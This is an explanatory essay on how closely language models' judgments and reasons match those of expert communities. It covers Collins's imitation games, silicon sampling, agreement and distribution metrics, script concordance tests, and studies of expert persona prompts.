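# How faithfully language models simulate the reasoning standards of expert communities

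## What a field counts as good evidence, and what it means to simulate it

A large language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on a very large body of human writing. Users often ask one to answer as a member of a profession, such as an epidemiologist, economist, judge or security engineer. Some researchers use the answers in place of survey responses from real people, and others rely on them in reviews, risk estimates and safety tests. These uses all depend on fidelity, which is how closely a model's judgments, and the reasons behind them, match those of the experts it simulates.

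Fidelity differs from accuracy, since a model may be right where the experts are wrong. A model may also agree with the experts for reasons they would reject. For instance, it might dismiss a weak study because the journal is obscure, when the experts dismissed it because it had no control group. So it helps to ask separately whether a model is right, whether it agrees with experts, and whether it agrees for their reasons.

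### One claim, two fields

Suppose a hospital reports that patients on a new infusion pump, a software-controlled device that feeds drugs into a vein, suffered twice as many overdoses as patients on the old one. An epidemiologist, who studies patterns of disease and harm in populations, would want to know who got the new pump. If the intensive-care wards got it first, its patients were sicker and on more dangerous drugs to begin with, and that alone could produce the difference, a problem called confounding. The epidemiologist would also ask whether the hospital assigned pumps at random or someone went back through the records after a complaint. They would consider the size of the effect too, because hidden differences between patients explain away a 10% rise more easily than a doubling, though a doubling from two cases to four could be luck.

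A security engineer would hardly care about the ratio, and would ask what input makes the pump deliver the wrong dose and whether a second person can reproduce the failure on the same software version. The engineer would also ask who could supply that input, whether a nurse by mistyping, someone on the hospital network, or anyone on the internet. One reproducible failure establishes the flaw even if no patient has been harmed, whereas one case establishes very little for the epidemiologist.

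Experts in different fields can judge the same evidence differently without being careless, because they follow different evidentiary norms. These norms are a field's rules or habits about what counts as evidence, how much is enough, and what should raise doubt. Expert communities, the practitioners who train, review and correct one another, maintain them.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the classic account of such differences in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his layout, a claim rests on data, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" shows how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal gives the conditions under which it fails. For the epidemiologist, the data are overdose rates, the warrant is that a difference between comparable groups points to a cause, and the rebuttal is "unless the groups were not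 comparable". For the engineer, the data are a crash log and a set of steps, and the rebuttal is "unless nobody else can reproduce the crash".

The philosopher David Godden explains that the layout of an argument and the force of words like "probably" are the same in every field, while the type of data, the backing and the criteria for judging an argument depend on the field. It follows that there is more than one legitimate set of standards, and Godden worries that talk of argument fields ends in relativism. If every field sets its own standards, astrologers can set theirs. Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, argues from an analysis of warrants that relativism does not follow. Toulmin later took a historical view in *Reasoning in Theory and Practice* (2004), where he held that the most reflective and best-informed people in an area refine its standards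 and that their successors will move beyond them. This view gives some grounds for rejecting the astrologers' standards, and it also means that anyone simulating a field is simulating standards that change over time.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and found that they differ even in how much value they give a measurement. Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes how particle physicists say that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". To obtain the strength of the strong nuclear force, for example, they count two kinds of collision event and take the ratio. They then simulate the theory and the whole detector to see how that ratio would change with the strength of the force, and find the strength at which the simulated ratio matches the measured one.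 They spend much of their effort studying their own apparatus, because false signals far outnumber real ones. One experiment expected about 40 events containing a top quark among six million candidates it had already selected. Knorr Cetina likens molecular biology to blind variation and selection by success, in which researchers vary a procedure and keep what works. An instruction to reason "like a scientist" therefore doesn't specify which field's standards to use.

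### Handbook, practice and stereotype

Even within one field, a model could reproduce the official standard, the practised standard or the outsider's stereotype. The official standard is set out in handbooks, guidelines and checklists, such as GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. The practised standard is how working members of the field judge a paper or a bug report. The outsider's stereotype consists largely of surface cues, which are features that often accompany good evidence but do not make it good, such as jargon, a cautious tone and the reminder that correlation is not causation.

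Harry Collins, a sociologist who followed the physicists searching for gravitational waves for 45 years, has documented how far practice can lie from the handbook. Collins sent a small group of them a paper by a university physicist that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations mostly explained. None of them meant to follow it up. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons, which Collins pieced together from the answers and from knowledge of the field:

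- training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere;
- the style was subtly off;
- they had never heard of the journal;
- they had never heard of the author;
- they had never come across this or similar work by the author;
- the author had little record of accomplishment;
- the journal and the paper drew on a closed circle of authors and citations;
- the paper belonged to a familiar type of attack on relativity that the field considered long dead.

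Almost none of this is written down as a rule. Collins and Thorne think one could build a self-citation index to capture the closed circle, but nobody could say where to set the threshold.

Several of these reasons would count as surface cues if an outsider used them. "I have never heard of the author" is informative only when it comes from a physicist who knows nearly everyone in the field. The physicists knew that the habit has a drawback, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". A model that marks down obscure authors could match the physicists' verdicts quite well without the familiarity with the field that justifies them.

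### Fluency without practice

The question of whether anyone can acquire a practised standard through language alone predates language models. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace their answer to disputes about artificial intelligence in the 1990s. They separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as its practitioners do. A person gains interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation, without ever doing the work. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that such a person could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test conducted only in language. They call it a bold conjecture and admit that it is hard to prove or disprove.

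An argument from 2000 shows the level of understanding they have in mind. Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough, and that the extra length of the four-kilometre detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with power recycling, a way of building up the laser light that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could introduce new noise, though only of a tedious technical kind. Collins could not have done the calculation, but he applied an evidentiary norm by asking whether evidence from one set-up carried over to another.

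Collins and Evans tested for interactional expertise by adapting the Imitation Game, the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions a real member and a pretender. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two trials with Collins as the pretender. In the first, nine gravitational-wave physicists read seven questions with paired answers from Collins and a real physicist. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The organisers had ruled out mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style, so the trial tested little beyond the ability to talk about the subject.

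The second trial, in 2015, had eight new questions, more kinds of respondent and more kinds of marker. The highest possible score was 32.

| Who wrote the answers | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
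| Social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists distinguished the insiders from everyone else, including scientists who worked down the corridor, while the outside social scientists gave everyone about the same mark. Both groups of markers were small (four physicists and two social scientists), but the result matters for evaluating simulated experts because a panel of lay readers may be unable to recognize the expertise it is supposed to measure.

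Collins also found that the skill decays. One of Collins's answers about noise underground had been correct a decade earlier, but researchers had since changed their minds. A few emails easily fixed that. Knowing whom to take seriously was harder, because Collins roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people emailing about the first detection in September 2015.

### What a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and its internal weights are adjusted to make the correct continuation more likely. The training text includes books, articles and much of the open internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In the second stage, which Collins (2024) describes for ChatGPT in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, people write example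 answers and rank the model's own answers. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

A persona prompt tells the finished model to answer as a certain kind of person, for example "You are a security engineer with twenty years' experience". It ordinarily changes only the text that the model continues, not the weights. The training text includes handbooks, some shop talk among practitioners, and a great deal of journalism and fiction about experts, so the prompt could elicit any of the three standards. The ranking stage may favour the stereotype if the people doing the ranking are as easily satisfied as the outside markers in Collins's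 second game.

Collins thinks the practised standard is mostly out of reach for language models. Scientists learn what to read, and above all what to ignore, by talking face to face in small, selective groups. A model takes in both core and fringe work. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write a journal article on LIGO's supposed detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models flagged this, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a system at all.

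The same study also has evidence on the other side. Two experts scored the unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 between 6 and 10 out of 10 on five questions about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. It did well because mainstream physics dominates what people write about physics. The team then gave the same model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Its answers stayed fluent and detailed, but its scores fell to zero or close to it. This shows that a lay reader could not tell from the fluency which standard the model was applying. It does not prove that the model has no standards of its own, since it was following instructions.

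Collins and Thorne go further, arguing that models improve chiefly because people write down more solutions. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle, set after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning a car. All 20 models advised switching. The researchers also kept answers from ten of 14 people, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. But Collins and Thorne also predicted that later models would pass once the puzzle had been discussed in print, so a later success would fit their theory as well as this failure does. Testing the theory would require a steady supply of unpublished puzzles.

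No one seems to have answered Collins directly on this point, but *What Do Large Language Models Know* (Budding, 2025) defends a view that seems to conflict with it. The paper argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has such knowledge of a rule when a single inner structure causes all the behaviour that fits the rule, whether or not the system can state it. Collins instead uses "tacit" for a property of groups that individuals pick up by belonging to them. Both could be right. A model might hold an unwritten norm in its weights, provided that the norm left enough traces in text.

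Collins's own theory holds that a person can acquire expertise in a field through its language, without practicing it. A machine trained on language therefore seems an obvious candidate to do the same. Collins replies that this language is spoken, and that newcomers learn it through a structured apprenticeship. Yet Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" the physicists' criteria through written sources, and that a model placed inside a research community might learn from its talk. Whether models can learn a field's criteria in these ways therefore needs to be tested by experiment, field by field.

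### From simulated voters to simulated experts

The first experiments simulated voters. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022; journal version 2023) proposed silicon sampling, which replaces human survey respondents with a model answering under many personas. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, short first-person backstories stating a respondent's demographic traits, and had it complete the survey answer. They could correct for groups over-represented in the training text by choosing the mix of backstories. They argued that the model contained many biases rather than one, and that the right backstory could draw out a particular group's attitudes. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and reported strong evidence of it for American politics.

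Later results were mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one success in market research, where simulated respondents in 57 surveys on personal-care products ranked the products by purchase intent about 90 percent as reliably as people do when asked twice. In data from the European Social Survey, adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, which still left a large gap. Newer models have not closed it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 with two ways of generating respondents, and both produced results that differed meaningfully from the human samples.

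*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a tuned model chose the same option in all 200 calls when it had to give one answer at a time. When it had to describe the spread of answers in a single call, it gave the correct split of 70 to 30. A model that can recite a field's standards may likewise fail to apply them to a particular case.

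A simulation of voters mainly needs to match the spread of their answers, because a party preference can't be wrong. Experts can be wrong and are expected to give reasons, so a simulation of them must also reproduce how they reason. A simulated panel of epidemiologists could reject the infusion-pump report in the same proportion as a real panel, but for poor reasons, such as the hospital's small size and the report's bad typesetting.

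## How fidelity to experts is measured

To measure fidelity, researchers put the same questions to a model and to a reference panel of real experts, then compare the model's answers with the panel's. They can do this in several ways, and when they use the easier methods, a model can score well without applying any of the field's standards of evidence.

### Matching the panel's answers

The crudest comparison counts how often the model picks the modal answer, meaning the one that most panel members chose:

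agreement = questions on which the model gives the modal answer ÷ all questions

*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* measured how often models agreed with the 2025 St. Gallen panel, a group of breast cancer specialists who vote on disputed treatment questions. The models' first choices agreed with the panel on 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the study counted top-two choices instead and left out questions with only two options.

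Such figures are hard to interpret because the specialists also disagree with each other. If they split 51 to 49 on whether to give chemotherapy, a model that gives the minority answer is penalized as much as one that gives an answer no specialist would accept.

A better measure compares the whole spread of answers. Suppose ten epidemiologists rate how strongly the infusion-pump report supports a causal link, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). Two choose 2, six choose 3 and two choose 4. A model answering under ten personas chooses 3 every time. It has matched the modal answer perfectly and lost all the disagreement, a failure called homogenization. For ordered scales like this one, a common measure is the Wasserstein distance:

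distance = sum over the scale points k of |F(k) − G(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of experts who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The shares differ by 0.2 at both point 2 and point 3, so the distance is 0.4. Answers would have to move an average of 0.4 points to turn one distribution into the other.

### Matching which answers go together

Experts' opinions on different questions tend to go together. For example, five of the ten epidemiologists might think observational data can justify a safety warning and also want the pump withdrawn, while the other five reject both. A model could produce five simulated experts who accept the data but oppose withdrawal, and five who reject the data but want the pump withdrawn. It would match the five-to-five split on each question, but no simulated expert would hold the same pair of views as a real one.

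A correlation catches this. For two yes/no questions it is

φ = (YY × NN − YN × NY) ÷ √(product of the four totals)

where YY counts the people who answered yes to both, YN those who answered yes then no, and so on. The four totals are the numbers of yes and no answers to each question. The real panel has φ = 1 and the simulated one has φ = −1.

Correlations between pairs of questions can still miss a failure that involves three. Suppose real respondents to three yes/no questions always give an even number of yeses, simulated respondents always give an odd number, and each group is divided equally among its four possible patterns of answers. Every question then splits evenly in both groups and every pairwise correlation is zero, but the groups share no pattern of answers.

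Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared whole respondents. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one. Their respondent coverage gap is

RCG = D(human to nearest simulated) ÷ D(human to nearest other human)

where D is the 95th percentile of the distances, a choice that keeps a few odd respondents from deciding the result. A value near 1 means that the simulated people cover the real ones about as well as a second human sample would. A companion measure, the off-support ratio (OSR), starts from each simulated respondent instead and replaces the top line with the distance to the nearest human. An OSR above 1 means that the model is producing people unlike anyone in the sample. If the OSR is below 1 while the coverage gap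 is above 1, the model is crowding its respondents around a few typical profiles.

The researchers had six models simulate US respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers social, religious and political values, and the American National Election Studies (ANES). The models received demographic attributes such as sex and age, plus a few of each respondent's earlier answers. For comparison, the researchers fitted three simple statistical generators to the human data. "Marginals" draws each answer independently from the human split on that question, "Copula" also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions, and "LCA" treats the population as a mix of two types of respondent.

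| Generator | RCG, WVS | RCG, ANES | OSR, WVS | OSR, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| gemini-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 | 0.989 | 1.078 |
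| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| LCA | 1.105 | 1.143 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Every model covered the human respondents worse than Marginals, a statistical generator that ignores all connections between a person's answers. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical generators, which had access to the respondents they were trying to cover. Part of the gap also came from the models' errors on single questions. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected those errors, the models' scores on the WVS fell to between 1.126 and 1.150, slightly better than Marginals. This suggests the models captured some of the connections between answers, though less than a table of pairwise correlations does. Larger models, more reasoning effort and a full history of earlier answers helped in some cases, but no setting beat Copula.

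Kumagae and Kaneko's human respondents were members of the public. The method would be hard to apply to experts because it used only demographic groups with at least 100 respondents, and few expert panels are that large.

### Responding to the same features of a case

All of these measures compare answers, so they don't show whether a model reached its answers for the experts' reasons. To test this, researchers have to change the facts of a case and check whether the model's judgment changes when the experts' does.

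Suppose experts accept papers with sound designs and reject the rest, while a model bases its decisions only on whether the prose is polished. Careful researchers often write carefully, so in an ordinary set of 100 papers, the model might make the same decision as the experts on 90.

| | Ordinary set | Crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design, polished prose | 45 | 25 |
| Sound design, clumsy prose | 5 | 25 |
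| Flawed design, polished prose | 5 | 25 |
| Flawed design, clumsy prose | 45 | 25 |
| Papers on which the model matches the experts | 90 | 50 |

The model matches the experts on 90 papers in the ordinary set. In the crossed set, which has 25 papers of each kind, it matches them on 50, no better than a coin toss. The same set also gives a measure of how much each feature matters:

effect of design = share of sound papers accepted − share of flawed papers accepted

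In the ordinary set, the model accepts 45 of the 50 sound papers and 5 of the 50 flawed ones. That gives an apparent design effect of 0.8, although the model did not use the design. In the crossed set, the effect is zero. With more features, a researcher can fit a regression to estimate a weight for each one and compare the model's weights with the experts'. If polished prose sways the experts a little, a faithful simulation would also give prose a small weight.

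*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes a test in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios while keeping the wording similar. People changed their ratings to fit the new meaning, while the models tended to give nearly the same ratings as before.

An easier approach is to ask the model for its reasons, but Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that a coherent rationale may not describe how the model produced its answer. The prose-reading model could easily justify a verdict with a paragraph about control groups, so its answers to crossed cases are better evidence of how it reaches its verdicts.

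### The human ceiling

A model that agrees with experts 65% of the time may be doing badly or very well, depending on how often the experts agree with one another (the human ceiling). In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated how likely flaws in a study were to have distorted its findings. Its rating exactly matched the human consensus in 64.5% of about 1,000 judgments, while two human reviewers matched each other in 81.2%. Counting near misses such as "low" and "probably low" as agreement narrowed the gap, with the model at 91.4% and the humans at 97.5%.

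The same study reported a kappa of only 0.199 for the model's exact ratings. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. If two reviewers each rate 95 of 100 studies as low risk, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of just 0.16. Kappa was also very low between the human reviewers, so the model's low kappa is by itself weak evidence that it did worse than they did.

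A model can also be closer to an expert consensus than the experts are to one another. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* compared ratings of immunotherapy videos on DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of health information. ChatGPT-5.5 differed from the oncologists' consensus by 4.65 points on average and Gemini by 16.11, while the error between experts was 6.51. This does not show that ChatGPT-5.5 is a better judge than an oncologist, because a consensus cancels out much of the individual experts' random error. A model that reliably gives a typical answer will therefore be closer to the consensus than the experts are to one another, even if it detects nothing that they missed.

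### The alternative annotator test

How close to the ceiling is close enough? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human annotators (people who label or rate items) and between 50 and 100 items that they have rated. With experts judging papers, it works like this:

1. Set one expert aside. For each paper, work out what share of the remaining experts agree with the model, and what share agree with the absent expert.
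2. Find the fraction of papers on which the model's share is at least as high as the absent expert's. Call it ρ(model). Then find the fraction on which the expert's share is at least as high as the model's, and call it ρ(expert). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(expert) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than an expert.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the model's wins are false.
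5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high.

The test in step 3 is a paired t-test, with t = (d − ε) ÷ (s/√n). Here d is ρ(expert) − ρ(model), s is the standard deviation of that difference across papers, and n is the number of papers.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 papers the model fits the other experts better than the absent expert does on 15, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Then ρ(model) is 0.80, ρ(expert) is 0.85, and s is about 0.59. With ε = 0.1, t is −0.84 and the model does not win. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.53 and the model wins, even though it did slightly worse than the expert it would replace. If it does the same against each of the other experts, it passes the whole test.

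Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, whose annotators ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to achieve than passing on nine datasets with a model and prompt chosen in advance.

The test also can't detect when a model agrees with experts for the wrong reasons. Suppose that in the ordinary set of 100 papers, each expert misjudges one design in ten at random. Any two experts agree on about 82% of papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). By the same arithmetic, the prose-reading model agrees with each expert on about 82%, so it would pass the test given a modest allowance and enough papers.

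*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to cases where different experts rated different items. It tests whether a panel that mixes humans with a model agrees internally about as well as an all-human panel, and around 100 items are often enough. According to the paper, a pass does not show that the labels contain useful signal when human agreement is very low, and the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the humans.

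### Script concordance testing

Medical educators had a similar problem long before language models, because they needed to grade students on questions that divide experienced doctors. The script concordance test, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out in detail, deals with it by giving partial credit. Each item describes a patient and a hypothesis, then adds a piece of information. The candidate says how the information changes the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The credit is

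credit = panel votes for the chosen option ÷ panel votes for the modal option

Say the patient has chest pain, the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new information is a recent long flight. Ten panel members vote as follows:

| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| +1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| +2 | 3 | 0.6 |

A candidate who answers +1 gets full marks. Someone who chooses each option as often as the panel did averages only 0.76 (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The scoring therefore rewards consistently giving the panel's most common answer over reproducing its disagreement. Real experts score well below 100%. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, by Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), 47 radiation oncologists averaged 76.7, 38 residents (doctors training in the specialty) 71.2, and 70 students 51.6. Goos, Schubach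 and colleagues (2016) note in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that other scoring rules reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave the test to ten language models in a study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They used 750 items from ten datasets and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the models' scores:

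| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The best models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%).

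The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. McCoy told The Gateway, a student newspaper, that about 30% of the items contained red herrings, details that should not change the diagnosis. According to the newspaper's article, *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, clinicians recognized and ignored these, while the models treated them as significant 90% of the time. This is close to a crossed-cue test, since a red herring looks like evidence but isn't. The models may have learned to do this from exam questions, where nearly every detail is relevant.

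McCoy and colleagues suspect that training models to reason step by step makes them commit too early. The evidence is mixed. The reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o3, another reasoning model, came first.

Later studies disagree about how far the weakness extends. Rao and colleagues (2026), as described by Jiang and colleagues, took 21 models through 29 standard cases in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst early on, when they tended to settle on one disease while several were still possible. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), however, found that o1-preview matched or exceeded physicians at reasoning under uncertainty. The same model scored 58.2% on script concordance, so whether it reasons like a doctor apparently depends a good deal on the test.

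Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, built a harder version of script concordance from real emergency-room records, with 787 items in 194 cases. New evidence arrives in steps, and at each step the model has to update its view of three to five competing diagnoses. Two physicians scored the steps independently and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so a model that matched them perfectly would be behaving quite unlike a physician. To allow for near misses, the researchers used a weighted kappa:

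κ(w) = 1 − (sum of w × observed counts) ÷ (sum of w × counts expected by chance)

The weight w is the gap between the two scores divided by 4. Answering +1 when the physicians said +2 therefore carries a quarter of the penalty for answering −2. However, answers are compared with the consensus instead of the panel's individual votes, so a defensible minority answer no longer earns credit for the panelists who chose it.

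All the models in McCoy's table date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current ones may do much better. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* lists a script concordance benchmark as "coming soon". These benchmarks are difficult to produce partly because panels take up a lot of experts' time. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explored having AI generate the tests, which saves some of that time. But if a model also supplied the panel's votes, a high score would only show that one model's answers matched another's.

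### Confidence and calibration

McCoy and colleagues call the overuse of extreme answers overconfidence. The word more often refers to poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

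Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of zero, even though its confidence scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

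Calibration measures accuracy rather than fidelity. If the experts in a field are overconfident, a faithful simulation of them will be badly calibrated. Measuring calibration also requires known correct answers, which script concordance items lack by design.

### Published answers and the analyst's choices

Many expert surveys are on the open internet, often with their results. The University of Chicago's panel of economists, for instance, publishes how each member voted. A model that saw the results in training can repeat them without any judgment of its own, a problem known as contamination. The same complaint is common in tests of medical AI. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how the company OpenEvidence raised it after general models beat specialist medical tools, including OpenEvidence's own, on popular benchmarks. The objection is fair, though OpenEvidence had an obvious interest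 in making it.

The best protection against memorized answers is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. Nine of McCoy's ten datasets had not been released before, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them. Another protection is to alter a published question so that the experts' answer should change, and see whether the model's does. Young economists also learn from published surveys, so a model's learning from them is a problem only when what it learned does not carry over to a new case.

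Even with clean questions, the result can depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the simulation. Cummins used 252 setups to simulate 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on racial preferences and one on the belief that people get what they deserve. The setups differed in the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, how much demographic information it received, and whether it answered the items together or separately. Cummins checked whether each setup ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of scores, and recovered the correlation between the scales. Setups that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

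Cummins also re-ran part of *Out of One, Many*, the study that introduced silicon sampling, using 66 configurations. That part compared the associations between survey answers in the human data with those in the simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so researchers using defensible methods could have reported anything from a near failure to a striking success. Researchers have the same freedom when they simulate experts, and small panels make it easier for a configuration to score well by chance. They can reduce this risk by choosing the configuration on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, or by publishing the scores of every configuration they tried.

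## What telling a model to be an expert changes

The persona prompt used to simulate an expert is often a single sentence. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guides or templates that assign a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer", on the theory that such words tend to accompany better answers. In controlled tests, the sentence changes how an answer looks far more reliably than it changes the answer's accuracy. Its effect on the model's standards of evidence is harder to determine because few of the tests measured it.

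### Exam questions

The most direct test is *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School. The researchers gave six models 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They ran each question 25 times per prompt because a model's answers vary from run to run. The prompts told the model to be a world-class expert in some field, a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, and a baseline prompt gave it no role.

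On GPQA, no expert role reliably beat the baseline in any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which is probably due to chance or a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 8.9 percentage points when told it was an engineering expert, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not improve.

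Roles lowered performance more easily than they raised it. The toddler and layperson roles reduced accuracy in several models. When the role named an expert from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials, usually citing a lack of expertise. A real economist might also decline a question on organic chemistry, so the refusals are consistent with the role. All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

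Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades free-form answers out of ten, expert roles gained 0.65 points on extracting information from a text and 0.60 on science and engineering, but lost 0.65 on coding. Hu and colleagues think the grading model gave higher science scores for tidier formatting, not for added facts. In one of their examples, a small model with no role correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. The same model in the role of a mathematics expert began by adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

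Part of the trouble in reading such results is that almost any added sentence can move a score. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 27 tasks. Their main measure is simple:

advantage = accuracy with the role − accuracy without it

For expert roles, the advantage was positive or not significant on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. The study also computed the advantage for details that should make no difference, such as the name Gustavo or a fondness for green, and took the worst result in each group. Some of these details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of a dozen names exaggerates the problem a little, but chance alone would not produce a drop that large on tasks with hundreds of questions.

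They also checked whether better-qualified roles did better, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Luz de Araujo and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely the order of results across personas matches the expected order, measured by Kendall's τ. This is narrower than comparing a model's reasons with an expert's. Four levels of education make six pairs, so if five come out as expected and one is reversed, τ is 0.67. Giving the persona more education or a closer specialism sometimes helped, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Anyone who compares "You are an epidemiologist" with no role therefore needs a third condition, with a meaningless added sentence, to check whether any extra text would have a similar effect.

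### Open-ended answers

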